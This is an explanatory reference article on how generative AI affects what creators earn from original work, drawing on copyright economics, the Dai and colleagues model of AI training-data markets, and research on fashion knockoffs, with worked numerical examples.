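# Generative AI in creative markets and the returns to originality

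## What an original work earns before and after it is copied

Generative models are AI systems that learn patterns from existing works and produce new text, images, sound or video. They reached a wide public in 2022. Someone with little training can now cheaply make a passable illustration, song or short novel, including one in another creator's style. Style here means the recognisable manner that a creator's works share, as distinct from the content of any one work.

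Economists and creators disagree about how generative AI affects the income of people who make original work. Some argue that cheap imitation destroys the reward for originality, because rivals copy a new style before its maker has earned much from it. Others argue that copying often helps the maker by spreading the style and sending buyers back to its source. A third argument is that when works cost less to make, more people make them, buyers find more that they like, and the market grows.

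All these claims bear on the return to originality, which is what a creator earns from making something new, minus costs, compared with what the same person would earn by imitating. An illustrator who makes a decent living from an original style has still made a financial mistake if drawing in an already popular style would have paid better.

### High costs first, cheap copies after

Landes and Posner (1989), in *An Economic Analysis of Copyright Law*, separate the cost of creating a book, mostly the author's time plus editing and typesetting, from the cost of printing and distributing each copy. The cost of creating the book is the same whether it sells ten copies or a million, and someone who copies it avoids nearly all of that cost. If anyone may copy the book, competition pushes its price down to the cost of one more copy, so the author cannot recover the cost of creating it and probably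 never writes it.

*Identifying the Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence for Copyright Policy* (Lutes, 2025) notes that one more copy of a digital work costs effectively nothing to make. The volume presents the views of economists whom the US Copyright Office convened, though the Office takes no position on it. In its account, the harm from copying depends on how fast the price falls, because a creator can recover the cost of the work first if the price falls slowly enough.

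Landes and Posner observed in 1989 that copying takes time, during which the original publisher has no competition. This head start, called lead time, is the period between a new style's success and the arrival of copies on the market. They wrote that technology was already shortening it. They added, however, that when demand for a work is strong but brief, as with a fad, the creator may collect most of the money before any copy is ready, and so has less need of legal protection.

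Copyright is the usual remedy for literal copying, but it covers expression and not style, so someone who imitates a style has always had more legal room than someone who reprints a book. The main obstacle for imitators was practical, since making a new work in the same style took skill and time.

### Waiting for the winner

Creators usually bear the cost of a work before they know whether it will sell. Caves (2006), in *Organization of Arts and Entertainment Industries*, calls this basic property of creative goods "nobody knows", after a Hollywood saying. He argues that what buyers will pay stays highly uncertain until the producer has spent all the money and shown them the finished work. The rewards are also very uneven. *Creative Ownership in the Age of AI* (2026) cites several papers that find heavy-tailed returns to films, academic papers and artworks, which means that a small number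 of works take a large share of the money or attention.

*Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) suggests that even a record label with perfect knowledge of its songs would often fail to predict which ones would succeed. In the experiment, 14,341 people could listen to 48 unknown songs and download the ones they liked. Some participants saw only the names of bands and songs. Others were split at random among eight separate "worlds" and also saw how often earlier participants in their world had downloaded each song. The best songs, judged by the choices of people who saw no download counts, rarely did badly, and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. A stronger popularity signal made success both more unequal and harder to predict.

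Imitators can exploit this uncertainty. Barnett, Grolleau and El Harbi (2008), in *The Fashion Lottery*, describe how an elite fashion house commits itself to colours, then fabrics, then cuts over 12 to 18 months, with almost no information about which designs will sell that season. A few designs become hits and the rest go to clearance. The simplest way to manage that risk, they observe, is to wait until a design is a hit and then release an imitation. Landes and Posner add that hits are unusually attractive to copy, because their price has to compensate the creator for the risk of failure as well as the cost of the work. In fashion, production schedules offered some protection, because imitators usually had to wait for the next season or use much poorer fabric.

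People seem to build on popular work more when they can see what is popular. Gautheron, Marjieh and colleagues (2026), in *Popularity Feedback Constrains Innovation in Cultural Markets*, had 1,008 people edit small black-and-white pixel images. Each participant chose one image from a market of up to twelve, changed between 1 and 24 pixels, and tried to make an image that later participants would choose. In half of the 128 markets, participants could see how often others had chosen each image. In these markets, they favoured images that were already popular, and the odds that they would turn an image into something fundamentally different were 16 percent lower than in the other markets. Nobody in the experiment sold anything or paid to start afresh, so it is evidence that visible popularity influences what people make, but not much evidence about profit.

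### What generative models change

Generative models make it easier to imitate a style, since the model supplies the skill and the hours. They also make it easier to create something new. In *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*, Reimers and Waldfogel (2026) count new ebooks on Amazon and find that monthly releases rose from about 100,000 to a peak above 300,000 between 2022 and late 2025. They attribute the increase to language models, which make books easier to produce.

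Cheaper works can compete with an original even when they don't imitate any particular creator. The Lutes volume gives the example of a singer who buys songs from songwriters. If a model produces songs that are good enough and much cheaper, the singer may stop buying from songwriters, even if the new songs don't resemble any existing ones. This is substitution, in which a buyer takes a copy or an AI work instead of the original. Not every AI work replaces a sale. A beginner who could never have afforded a songwriter can now make a record that would not otherwise exist, without reducing any songwriter's income.

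Copies can also help the originator through a discovery effect, in which a copy draws buyers' attention to the original and so raises its sales. Landes and Posner note that a reproduction of a famous painting is a poor substitute for the painting and may advertise the artist. They also warn that the copier may be taking money the artist would have made by selling reproductions.

### A worked example

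A short formula makes it easier to see how these forces combine. It is this reference's own illustration, with round numbers that make the arithmetic easy and measure nothing. The originator of a successful style nets

V = m × [L + s × (H − L)] − C

Here m is monthly earnings while the style is unique, L is the lead time in months, and H is the number of months the style stays in demand. After copies arrive, the originator keeps a share s of the old earnings for the remaining H − L months. C is the cost of creating the style. An imitator enters when the lead time ends, earns a fraction q of m for H − L months, and pays a small cost c:

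q × m × (H − L) − c

Suppose a style costs $20,000 to create and earns $2,000 a month for the 24 months it stays in demand. Once copies appear, the originator keeps half the monthly earnings. An imitator pays $1,000 to get started and earns 30 percent of the original $2,000, or $600 a month. If copies appear after a year, the originator earns $24,000 in the first year and $12,000 in the second, for a net of $16,000 after the cost of creating the style. The imitator earns $600 a month for twelve months and nets $6,200. The table varies the lead time and then the share the originator keeps.

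| Lead time (L) | Share kept (s) | Originator nets | Imitator nets | Return to originality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 0.5 | $16,000 | $6,200 | +$9,800 |
| 1 month | 0.5 | $5,000 | $12,800 | −$7,800 |
| 1 month | 0.9 | $23,400 | $12,800 | +$10,600 |

With a lead time of one month, the originator still makes money, but imitation is more profitable. Imitation becomes the more profitable choice when the lead time falls to just under six months. If the originator keeps 90 percent of earnings after the copies arrive, originality is more profitable even with a one-month lead, and keeping about two thirds would make the two equally profitable.

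The formula makes originality look more profitable than it is, because it describes a style that has already succeeded. If failed styles earn nothing, a creator must succeed in five of nine attempts to break even, even with a year's lead time, and in four of five with a month's. Few creators manage that. Imitators avoid the cost of failures by copying only styles that have succeeded.

The money an original work earns is an imperfect predictor of who will stop creating. Caves argues that artists value the work for its own sake and accept lower pay than they could get elsewhere. Landes and Posner mention the prestige, higher salaries and consulting fees that come with publication. Creators with these rewards may carry on long after imitation starts to pay better.

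### Where the three views part

People who fear imitation expect generative AI to shorten L, the originator's lead time. In the example, each lost month costs the originator $1,000 and gives the imitator $600, so a technology that cuts the lead time from a year to a month costs the originator $11,000. But L cannot fall below zero, so if human copyists had already cut it to a month, generative AI could cost the originator at most $1,000 more. The case for great harm therefore depends on lead times having been long before generative models arrived, which makes measurements of them important.

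Whether copying helps the originator depends on s, which combines the substitution and discovery effects. If s exceeds 1, the originator earns more per month after the copies arrive than before, and benefits from quick copying. The imitator can still benefit more. With s at 1.1, each month of earlier copying brings the originator an extra $200 and the imitator $600, which moves the gap between originating and imitating in the imitator's favour. For faster copying to widen the originator's advantage, s would have to exceed 1 + q, or 1.3 in the example.

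A high s also depends on how imitations lead buyers back to the original. Barnett and colleagues describe a flattery effect, where imitations raise the value of the original, and a sampling effect, where someone tries the imitation and later buys the original. The flattery effect, at least, requires that buyers can tell the two apart. A famous painter's work probably meets that condition, but a little-known illustrator's may not, because an image in the same style can circulate without a name and lead no one to the illustrator.

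The case for cheaper production rests on C and m. In the example with a month's lead time and s at 0.5, imitation was more profitable than originality. If generative models halve both costs, the originator nets $15,000 and the imitator $13,300, so originality becomes more profitable again. This happens because C is much larger than c, so an equal percentage cut saves the originator $10,000 and the imitator $500.

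But other people's costs fall too. Landes and Posner reason that demand for any one work falls as the number of competing works rises, and Caves stresses that many creative goods are close substitutes. The result can be market dilution, a fall in earnings per work because many substitutable works enter faster than demand grows. With both costs halved, m has to drop only about 15 percent, to just under $1,700 a month, before imitation pays better again.

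Whether m falls that far depends on how buyers respond. The Lutes volume explains that if cheaper production lowers prices, and people consume many more works as a result, demand for human creators can rise; otherwise it falls. The volume also points out that when nobody can predict which works will be hits, cheaper production leads to more attempts, some of which will succeed. Buyers benefit from this, but the typical creator could still earn less, because more hits overall need not mean more hits per creator.

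### Separating the effect of AI from everything else

Comparing earnings before and after 2022 is not enough to answer these questions, because tastes, prices and the wider economy were also changing. Much of the later evidence therefore comes from difference-in-differences, a method that estimates an effect by comparing the change in an exposed group with the change in a similar unexposed group. If illustrators' income fell by 20 percent after image generators arrived, while income in a comparable trade that the generators barely affected fell by 5 percent, the estimated effect of the generators would be a fall of 15 percentage points. The estimate is valid only if the two groups' incomes would have moved in parallel without the generators.

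Reimers and Waldfogel apply this logic to books. They compare the Amazon categories where releases grew fastest with the others, and find that the average number of ratings per book, their measure of usage, fell further in the fast-growing ones. The comparison can't detect a fall in earnings that affects both groups equally. This matters for claims about m, because AI-written books reached the slower categories as well.

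## The case that cheap imitation lowers the return to originality

Writers' organisations and several copyright scholars expect generative models to leave original creators worse off. They worry that copies will arrive before a creator has earned back the cost of a work, and that almost anyone can now imitate a style that once took skill to copy. They also argue that the sheer number of cheap works will take sales from original ones, even if the cheap works aren't very good and copy nobody in particular. A recent economic theory predicts that if AI companies paid for the works they train on, the payments would discourage the most original creators the most.

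### Copies that arrive at once

The Authors Guild, an American organisation of professional writers, told the US Senate in 2023 that without limits on generative AI, the copyright incentives behind original work "will be rendered meaningless", according to a summary of the testimony in its *Industry & Advocacy News*. Landes and Posner made a free-riding argument about reprinted books, in which rivals profit from a work without having paid to create it, and the Guild's argument extends this to imitations.

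Some imitators don't wait for a work to succeed. In its guidance for the US government's AI action plan, the Authors Guild describes scam publishers who use AI to produce books on the same topics as forthcoming titles, which can leave the author with no lead time. It also mentions AI-written conclusions to George R.R. Martin's unfinished series *A Song of Ice and Fire*.

Originators may still recover the cost of creating a style. Take the earlier example of a style that costs $20,000 to create and earns $2,000 a month for 24 months. If copies appear on the first day, the originator loses money only if the copies take more than 58 percent of those earnings. As with a one-month lead, an originator who keeps half still makes money, but less than the imitator. If half of all new styles earn nothing, however, an originator must keep 83 percent of the earnings from the successful ones to break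 even, rather than 42 percent.

In comments to the White House, the Authors Guild (2025) supported its case by putting the median income of full-time professional writers at $20,000 a year from all writing-related work, and predicted that it would fall further. It also cited a 42 percent drop in income. But its guidance for the action plan dates that drop to between 2009 and 2018 and the $20,000 figure to 2022, so generative AI can have had little to do with either. The figures are better evidence of how exposed writers are, since someone who earns $20,000 a year can't lose much more before looking for another job.

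### When skill stops protecting a style

Copyright has never covered style, yet many illustrators have made a living from a distinctive one. In *The New Art Forgers*, Geddes (2025) argues that they could do without legal protection because few people could imitate them convincingly. She draws on the legal scholar Harry Surden, who noticed that practical obstacles often protect people as a law would, without anyone realising it. For example, sensitive information in American court records was hard to exploit when finding it meant searching through hundreds of paper files. Electronic records removed that obstacle, although nobody had decided to make the information easier to find.

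Art forgery shows how hard imitation used to be. The Dutch painter Han van Meegeren sold a museum a fake Vermeer for half a million guilders, and Geddes thinks van Meegeren and other forgers became famous partly because their skill was so rare. The South Korean illustrator Kim Jung Gi, who drew intricate scenes from memory in front of audiences, died on 3 October 2022. Three days later, a developer released an AI model he had trained on Kim's drawings, which let anyone make pictures in Kim's style. In 2023 the New York artist Tomer Hanuka found 400 images in his style on sale under his name.

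Geddes thinks that generative AI also weakens the informal rules that creative communities enforce. French chefs, for example, shame colleagues who use a recipe without credit and stop sharing information with them. That works because chefs need each other's good opinion, which an AI model doesn't.

Geddes distinguishes two harms. In Hanuka's case, buyers might take the imitation for the artist's own work, and a bad imitation could damage his reputation. In Kim's, people who had never heard of him might assume the style came from the developer or from whoever typed the prompt. The second harm weakens the discovery effect, which depends on buyers knowing the source. Geddes suggests that if Kim were alive, a notice that the model had trained on his work might lead some people to commission him. Without such a notice, the loss of the skill barrier can shorten an artist's lead time and reduce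 the share of earnings the artist keeps afterwards.

Even so, Geddes opposes a ban on imitating styles, which she values as homage and as a way for artists to show they belong to a movement. She wants Congress to let creators sue when someone falsely attributes work to them. The Guild has gone further and asked that AI companies pay writers for the use of their styles.

The barrier may not have fallen equally far in every medium. Geddes expects that a model asked for a new Stephen King novel would mostly reproduce the conventions of horror fiction, and that few readers would think King had written it. But readers can switch to an imitation without being fooled by it. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) argues that a distinctive style does not protect authors from replacement by fine-tuned models, which are finished models trained further on a small set of works, such as one author's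 books.

### Numbers instead of quality

According to the dilution argument, AI-generated works can reduce a creator's sales without imitating that creator. The US Copyright Office made this argument in 2025, in a passage that the copyright blog Copyhype quotes. It said that if thousands of AI-generated romance novels go on sale, the human-written novels that the AI trained on will probably sell fewer copies. The Office added that AI works can also dilute royalty pools, the shared funds from which some services pay creators.

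Jane Ginsburg, a copyright scholar at Columbia, and her co-authors argue in *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues, 2026) that researchers have concentrated on whether machine writing is good enough to replace human writing, when the larger problem may be scale. A mediocre novel that costs almost nothing to produce needs few readers to pay for itself, and hundreds of producers can each publish many. They contrast this with a college class, where enrolling weaker students lowers the average grade but not the stronger students' grades. In a book market, the newcomers compete with the stronger books for the same readers, so the stronger books can earn less too. Their sales data for self-published fiction on Amazon fit this account.

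AI-written books can dilute human authors' royalties from a shared pool even if no reader gives up a human-written book. Suppose a subscription service divides a fixed $100,000 a month according to pages read, and subscribers read 10 million pages a month, all by human authors. Each page earns one cent. If subscribers then also read 2.5 million pages of AI-written books, each page earns 0.8 cents and the human authors together lose $20,000 a month. The loss shrinks if the new books attract enough subscribers to enlarge the pool.

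Flooding may also change how people choose books. The Authors Guild (2026) describes an explosion of better AI-written books in 2025. It says these books, which readers often take some time to recognise as AI-written, make buyers wary of any book that nobody has personally recommended to them. Such caution would probably hurt unknown authors more than famous ones, whose names already work as a recommendation.

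Dilution can lower the return to originality even though it also lowers imitators' earnings, because the originator has much larger costs to cover. In the earlier example, with a full year's lead time, originality paid $9,800 more than imitation. A fall of about a third in both parties' monthly earnings would erase that advantage.

Some people who care about authors also criticize dilution. Authors Alliance's *Markets Markets Markets (Value!)* (2026) calls it the wrong way to think about market harm in copyright cases, and Lee (2025), in *Fair Use and the Origin of AI Training*, calls it a new and untested theory. Both object mainly to its use as a legal test. Authors' earnings could fall even if a court rejected dilution as a reason to find infringement. Chakrabarty and colleagues concede that readers might gain from more variety and lower prices, so the overall effect on welfare is unclear.

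### What an AI company would pay for original work

The Authors Guild wants AI companies to get permission and pay for the works they use. Without such licensing, it predicts on its *Artificial Intelligence* page, literature will become "homogenized mashups of what has come before". Dai, Farboodi and colleagues (2026) use a mathematical model in *Market Design for AI* and find that even if AI companies must pay for training data, the market gives creators too little reason to do original work.

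In their theory, several creators sell content to one AI company. The company wants to work out X, the best answer to a user's request. Each creator's work is an imperfect guide to X:

work of creator i = X + εᵢ + βᵢ × η

Here εᵢ is creator i's own error, which shrinks with effort, and η is a common factor, such as a fashionable convention or a widespread prejudice, that pulls many creators in the same direction. The number βᵢ measures how closely creator i follows it. In the theory's sense, a creator with a β near zero is original and one with a high β is conventional.

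Effort hᵢ costs the creator hᵢ²/2, leaving out a constant, so each extra unit is harder than the last. The company offers each creator a price per unit of effort, and the creator works until the next unit costs as much as it pays. It then combines all the works into its best estimate of X. It earns more when the estimate is more precise, where precision, K, is one divided by the variance of the error:

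K = Σhᵢ − (Σβᵢhᵢ)² / (1/v + Σβᵢ²hᵢ)

The sum Σhᵢ is everyone's total effort, and v is the variance of the common factor. The second term is the company's loss from many works sharing the same slant. Adding more works with that slant can't average this loss away.

The company underpays because it is the only buyer. To get more effort from a creator, it has to raise the price of every unit it buys from that creator, including those it could have bought for less. It therefore stops buying when the price reaches half of what an extra unit is worth to it. Society would do best if creators kept working until the next unit cost as much to produce as it was worth. Dai and colleagues prove that total precision is always below that level.

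A small calculation shows why original creators lose more. With one original creator (β = 0), one conventional creator (β = 1) and v = 4, the formula simplifies to K = h₁ + h₂/(1 + 4h₂), where h₁ is the original creator's effort and h₂ is the conventional creator's. The units are arbitrary.

| Creator | Best effort for society | Effort the company buys | Share of the best effort | Price per unit |
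|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (β = 0) | 1.00 | 0.50 | 50% | 0.50 |
| Conventional (β = 1) | 0.25 | 0.17 | 70% | 0.17 |

The company pays each creator half the value of an extra unit of their work. When it buys a smaller amount of conventional work, that work becomes less redundant, so the value of an extra unit rises from 0.25 to 0.35. This supports the price of conventional work and the effort put into it. The price of original work gets no such support, because an extra unit is always worth 1, however much the company has.

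Dai and colleagues call this the originality penalty. They prove that a fully original creator always supplies about half the ideal effort, while creators who are all equally conventional each supply about 79 percent in a very large market. The order can reverse if one creator's work is so derivative that the company would use it only to cancel out the common factor. In one example, the less derivative of two creators supplies 69 percent of the ideal effort and the more derivative one supplies 49 percent.

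Even with the penalty, the original creator in the table gets the higher price and, after the cost of effort, nets 0.125 against the conventional creator's 0.015. The penalty does narrow the gap between them, which would be 0.47 instead of 0.11 if both creators supplied the ideal effort and earned the full value of their last unit. The theory also fixes each creator's β in advance, so it describes how hard original creators work but leaves out the choice between original work and imitation, which the return to originality is meant to capture.

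### How a good AI system can spoil its own supply

Dai and colleagues then let the market run over time. The company holds a stock of original work, S_O, and a stock of conventional work, S_C, and both gradually go out of date. Conventional creators use AI tools, and rely on them more as the tools improve, so their works come to share more of the same slant. The theory represents this by making the uncertainty about that slant equal to λ × K, where λ is the strength of the effect. Precision is then approximately

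K = S_O + S_C / (1 + (σ² + λK) × β² × S_C)

where σ² is the part of the common factor's variance that doesn't depend on AI, and β is how far conventional creators follow the common factor.

Suppose all the original creators leave, so S_O falls to zero. With σ² and β both set at 1, even an unlimited supply of conventional work can't raise K above 1 if AI tools have no effect on how alike the works are (λ = 0), above 0.5 if λ is 2, or above one third if λ is 6. Original work has no such limit, and a stock of 5 would by itself give a precision of 5.

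Scarcity should push up the price of original work and bring its makers back. In this version of the theory it doesn't, because the company pays everyone the same price, on the assumption that it can't check how original a work is when it buys in bulk. As conventional work piles up, an extra unit of it becomes worth almost nothing, and the most the company will pay approaches

p* = 1 / (1 + N_C/N_O)

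where N_C and N_O are the numbers of conventional and original creators who sell at that price. If conventional creators outnumber original ones by nine to one, the price can't exceed 0.1, although a unit of original work may be worth as much as 1. Original creators who can earn more elsewhere leave, and as the old stock goes out of date, the AI system's precision sinks towards the ceiling.

Dai and colleagues call this the "curse of precision" because a better AI system makes its own future training data worse. It resembles model collapse, in which AI systems degrade after repeated training on their own output. But here human creators keep supplying new work, and the problem is homogenisation, a narrowing of the range of works produced. The result depends on original creators leaving, which the theory allows for but doesn't prove. It is also a mathematical result, not based on measurements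 of any real AI system.

### A collective seller

As a remedy, Dai and colleagues propose an intermediary that sells on behalf of all creators, somewhat as ASCAP licenses music for songwriters. ASCAP exists mainly to save buyers and sellers from negotiating thousands of separate deals. The proposed intermediary would also have to match the AI company's bargaining power.

Paying each creator the full value of an extra unit would bring out the ideal effort but leave the company with little profit. In the two-creator example, its profit would fall from 0.32 to 0.06, before any contribution to the intermediary's running costs, so the company might prefer to buy nothing. The intermediary therefore combines these unit prices with lump sums that divide the gains, giving a larger share to creators who contribute more to the total.

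With equal bargaining power, no running costs and nothing for either side to fall back on, the original creator in the example would net 0.25 instead of 0.125 and the conventional creator 0.047 instead of 0.015. The original creator's lump sum is negative, taking 0.25 out of unit payments of 1.00. The company would earn 0.30, slightly less than it makes by dealing with creators one at a time, so it would refuse to take part unless it got a better split or the law required it to. The total gain rises from 0.46 to 0.59, so a different split could leave all three better off.

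Dai and colleagues present this as a benchmark and admit that it assumes a lot. The intermediary must know how original each creator's work is, and creators have an incentive to exaggerate. It would probably need an exemption from antitrust law, and perhaps a rule that creators must join. Setting prices would also get harder over time, because a work made mainly to train AI has no market price to start from, unlike a novel that sells to readers.

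### Which results depend on a single buyer

The theory covers payments for training data but not whether readers will buy imitations. This omission matters most for its simplest result, that creators stop working altogether if AI companies can take their work for free. Creators in the theory stop because they have no other income. Real authors sell to readers, so free training alone would not make them stop. It could if the resulting AI works also took their readers, which is the claim in the free-riding and dilution arguments.

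The originality penalty depends heavily on there being only one buyer. If several AI companies competed for the same work and pushed payments up to four fifths of its value, the original creator in the example would put in 80 percent of the ideal effort and the conventional creator 89 percent, a gap of 9 percentage points instead of 20. If competition pushed payments up to the full value, the penalty would disappear.

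What the buyer wants also matters. In the theory, following the common trend always takes a work further from the best answer. That suits factual questions better than fiction, where many readers want the familiar ending and a company serving them might value original work less. Dai and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that originality would also be penalized when it doesn't improve quality. However, a company that wants to fine-tune a system on one particular novelist has only one possible seller, who can refuse the first offer.

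The curse of precision depends on the company paying all creators the same price. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that if the company could identify original work and pay more for it, original creators would have no reason to leave. Individual licences with well-known authors or publishers might allow this, but bulk purchases of web pages probably wouldn't.

Two results hold even without a single buyer or a single price. Each extra copy of an idea is worth less than the last to anyone trying to learn from it, so a company can't replace original work with a larger quantity of conventional work. Payment based on quantity alone rewards whoever can expand production most cheaply. The second result also applies to readers' markets. A subscription service that pays every author the same rate per page read rewards originality only when it leads people to read more pages.

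## The case that copying can raise the return to originality

American law lets anyone copy the cut of a dress, though trademarks protect a fashion brand's name and logo, and copyright can protect a picture printed on the fabric. American designers still bring out thousands of new designs every season, which they would be unlikely to do if free-riding destroyed the reward for originality. In *The Piracy Paradox*, the law professors Raustiala and Sprigman (2006) explain this by arguing that copying does originators little harm and may even help them.

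Fashion is a useful precedent for generative AI because designers have long faced cheap, legal imitation of their successful work, as illustrators and novelists do now.

### How copying sells the next design

Raustiala and Sprigman start from the fact that people buy clothes partly for status. A new design becomes more desirable as fashionable people take it up and less desirable once everybody has it. Cheap copies speed up both stages by making the design available to people who could not afford the original, and the people who wore it first then look for something else. Raustiala and Sprigman call this induced obsolescence. Ugg boots, for example, were a must-have in 2003 and 2004. Other firms copied them widely, and by early 2005 fashion writers were mocking anyone who still wore them.

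Unlike the flattery effect, induced obsolescence works even when buyers can't tell the copies from the original. Raustiala and Sprigman think better copies speed up the cycle, because early buyers lose their distinction sooner. If they are right, very good AI imitations would strengthen the mechanism.

They call their other mechanism anchoring. People can only follow a trend if they can tell what it is, and copying makes it visible by filling the shops with versions of a few themes. In the spring of 2005, dozens if not hundreds of versions of one loose, tiered "bohemian" skirt appeared, and anyone who cared about fashion could see what was in style. Knowing what is in style makes buying less risky, so people buy more.

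Clothes don't improve from year to year as phones do. Copying gives people a reason to replace a garment that still fits and isn't worn out.

The earlier formula for an originator's earnings covers only one style, so it omits this benefit, which comes from sales of the next style. In that example, a style cost $20,000 to create and earned $48,000 over 24 months, for a net of $28,000 if nobody copied it. Suppose that copying makes the style go out of fashion in 12 months and that its customers then buy a second design from the same maker. The two designs cost $40,000, so each has to earn $34,000 to leave the maker with the same $28,000. The maker can therefore lose up to 29 percent of the $48,000 on each design and be no worse off.

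That generous margin assumes that the second design succeeds and that customers return to the same maker. If the second design has only an even chance of success, a successful design must earn about $45,300, and the maker can afford to lose only 6 percent. Raustiala and Sprigman claim a benefit for the industry as a whole and accept that copying may hurt particular designers.

They offer a reason why those designers tolerate being copied. A house that sets the trend one season may follow another house's the next, and since original ideas are few, most houses will copy more often than they are copied. This may well explain why the industry has never united behind a change in the law. It gives weaker support to the claim that copying rewards originality, because a house that gains from being free to copy is earning a return on imitation.

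Raustiala and Sprigman also compare the United States with the European Union, which does protect fashion designs. They searched the EU's register for apparel designs entered between January 2004 and November 2005 and found 1,631. A single German firm had registered 409 of them, and at most about 800 were fashion designs rather than items such as plain T-shirts. They also found few lawsuits, and as much copying as in America. They conclude that the industry does well enough without protection that designers rarely use it. But EU law also protects unregistered designs against copying, so a designer whose dress will sell for one season has little reason to register it. The small number of lawsuits is therefore better evidence for their conclusion than the small number of registrations.

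### What stays scarce when imitation is cheap

Another argument for optimism, which doesn't depend on status, is that when one ingredient of a product becomes cheap, buyers have more to spend on the others. If anyone can get competent drawing or prose from a generative model, the ingredients that remain scarce are new ideas, the taste to pick one good version out of a hundred, and the knowledge that a particular person made the work.

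Suppose a client will pay up to $1,000 for an illustrated advertisement, $800 for the hours of drawing and $200 for the concept. If a model does the drawing for $50, the client could pay up to $950 for a better concept and be no worse off. The illustrator gets that money only if few other people can supply a concept as good. Otherwise rivals bid the fee down and the client keeps the saving.

The theory from Dai and colleagues gives some support to the idea that copying can raise the return to originality, because under the theory original work keeps its value no matter how much conventional work an AI company already has.

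But some of these ingredients don't stay scarce for long. An idea stops being scarce soon after publication, because imitators can see it in the finished work. Taste stays scarce longer, because every new work requires it. A known name stays scarce longest. Raustiala and Sprigman point out that other firms freely copy Chanel's signature jacket, yet Chanel still charges very high prices for its own because it has the reputation and the trademark. The scarcity argument therefore works best for people who are already well known, and only if buyers will pay more for a work because of who made it.

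### Joining a trend and copying a dress

Hemphill and Suk (2009), in *The Law, Culture, and Economics of Fashion*, agree that shared trends are good for designers but deny that this justifies closely copying a particular design.

Hemphill and Suk think people want their clothes to follow the same trends as everyone else's, which they call flocking, and also to look different, which they call differentiation. When floral prints are in fashion, many people want a floral dress, but few want the same one as someone else in the room. Twenty designers who each make their own floral dress satisfy both wishes. A replica of one designer's dress lets more people join the trend but adds no variety, and it competes directly with the dress it copies.

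On this view a trend can flourish without close copies, and low-priced clothing provides some evidence. Zara and H&M sell clothes that follow the latest runway shows, but their designers mostly reinterpret what they see. Forever 21 became notorious for selling near-replicas. When Hemphill and Suk searched for copyright and trademark suits filed between 2003 and 2008, they found 53 against Forever 21, two against H&M and none against Zara.

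Close copying also hurts some designers more than others. Copyists prefer successful designs that are easy to make and carry no logo. Hemphill and Suk give the example of a floral dress by the designers Dana Foley and Anna Corinna, which Forever 21 copied. The dress had a simple cut, no unusual fabric and no visible brand, and it sold for hundreds of dollars rather than thousands, so Forever 21's customers might have bought the original. Luxury houses suffer less because they have famous logos, costly materials and customers who would never consider the copy.

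Hemphill and Suk also cite a press report of an accessory designer whose monthly revenue fell from $50,000 to $10,000 after others imitated her work, which means she kept a fifth of her earnings. In the example given with the earlier formula, an originator who had a one-month lead and then kept a fifth would lose $8,800 on the style. We can't tell from one designer's story how common such losses are, and the worst-hit designers are the most likely to talk to a reporter. But her case shows that an industry can prosper while copying ruins the return on a particular original design.

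According to Hemphill and Suk, this uneven harm also changes what designers make. A firm that can protect its logo but not its designs has a reason to put the logo on everything. New designers, who have no logo worth protecting, have less reason to start.

Raustiala and Sprigman (2009), in *The Piracy Paradox Revisited*, reply that close copies make a style obsolete and signal a trend just as loose copies do, so the law has no reason to single them out. They also say that Hemphill and Suk do not answer the anchoring argument. They repeat that copying weakens some designers, but call it "a parasite that does not kill its host". Hemphill and Suk (2009), in *Reply*, reject induced obsolescence outright. They argue that fashions change mainly because people want to keep up with the times, and that copies play only a small part.

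Twelve years later, Raustiala and Sprigman returned to the paradox in *Faster Fashion* (2021). They keep both mechanisms, and argue that the freedom to copy speeds up a cycle that would exist anyway. Their main evidence is the industry's long record. In the 1930s an American cartel, the Fashion Originators' Guild, policed copying among its members. When the Supreme Court struck the arrangement down in 1941, the Guild's leaders predicted that the industry would wither, but it grew. In Raustiala and Sprigman's view, later predictions that the internet would destroy the industry by speeding up copying have also failed.

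Some firms now introduce 600 to 900 new items a week, and Raustiala and Sprigman accept that such rapid turnover uses more energy and creates more waste. They would address this with environmental taxes and rules that apply to every industry, and address sweatshops with labour standards, rather than use design rights for either problem. They also say that design rights are not essential to the fashion industry, though such rights may benefit some of its participants.

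The industry's growth since 1941 is good evidence against the claim that legal copying kills creative industries. It is much weaker evidence that copying caused the growth, since incomes also rose and clothes became far cheaper to make. It also doesn't show who earned the money, since a firm that launches hundreds of items a week may not have originated any of them.

### What a copy does to the design it copies

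Appel, Libai and Muller (2013), in *The Short- and Long-term Impacts of Fashion Knockoffs on Original Items*, estimated how copying affects a single design. They built a model of how a fashion spreads and fitted it to Google search data for 15 products. In their simulations, a copy reduced the value of the original's sales by 13 percent on average and did net harm in more than 97 percent of cases.

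They later replaced the search data with sales figures in *On the Monetary Impact of Fashion Design Piracy* (2017). They collected 300 pairs of originals and cheaper lookalikes from fashion blogs. Twenty of the originals had at least four years of usable monthly sales at a large American online retailer. These were seven handbags and thirteen items the researchers classed as apparel (eleven garments and two pairs of shoes).

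Their model adapts a standard description of how new products spread:

new buyers each month = (p + q × u) × (people who might still buy)

Here p is the influence of advertising and other outside sources, q is the influence of seeing other people with the design, and u is the share of the whole market currently using either the original or the copy. Each person has a limit. Once u passes it, they stop wearing the item if they own it, and lose interest if they were thinking of buying it.

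A copy raises u, which affects the original's sales in opposite ways. More people see the design and want it, but more people also reach their limit. Appel and colleagues call the first effect acceleration, which is close to the discovery effect, and the second overexposure. Some people also buy the copy instead of the original, and Appel and colleagues assume this substitution is rarer when the price gap is wider. The handbags cost about 40 times as much as their copies, so the model counts only 2.5 percent of copy buyers as lost customers. Apparel cost about five times as much as its copies, and the figure is about 20 percent.

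Appel and colleagues then simulated 10,000 products in each category, with and without a copy that arrived at the same time as the original. The table shows the copy's average effect on the present value of the original's revenue, meaning its future revenue discounted to today.

| Effect of a copy on the original | Handbags | Apparel |
|---|---|---|
| Acceleration | +19.2% | +6.4% |
| Substitution | −1.7% | −3.0% |
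| Overexposure | −54.5% | −13.6% |
| Total | −36.5% | −8.9% |

The effects interact slightly, so they don't add up exactly to the totals. Copies helped the original in 9.1 percent of the apparel simulations and 0.3 percent of the handbag ones. The 2018 published version also ranks overexposure as the largest effect, then acceleration, then substitution, though industry groups complain mostly about substitution.

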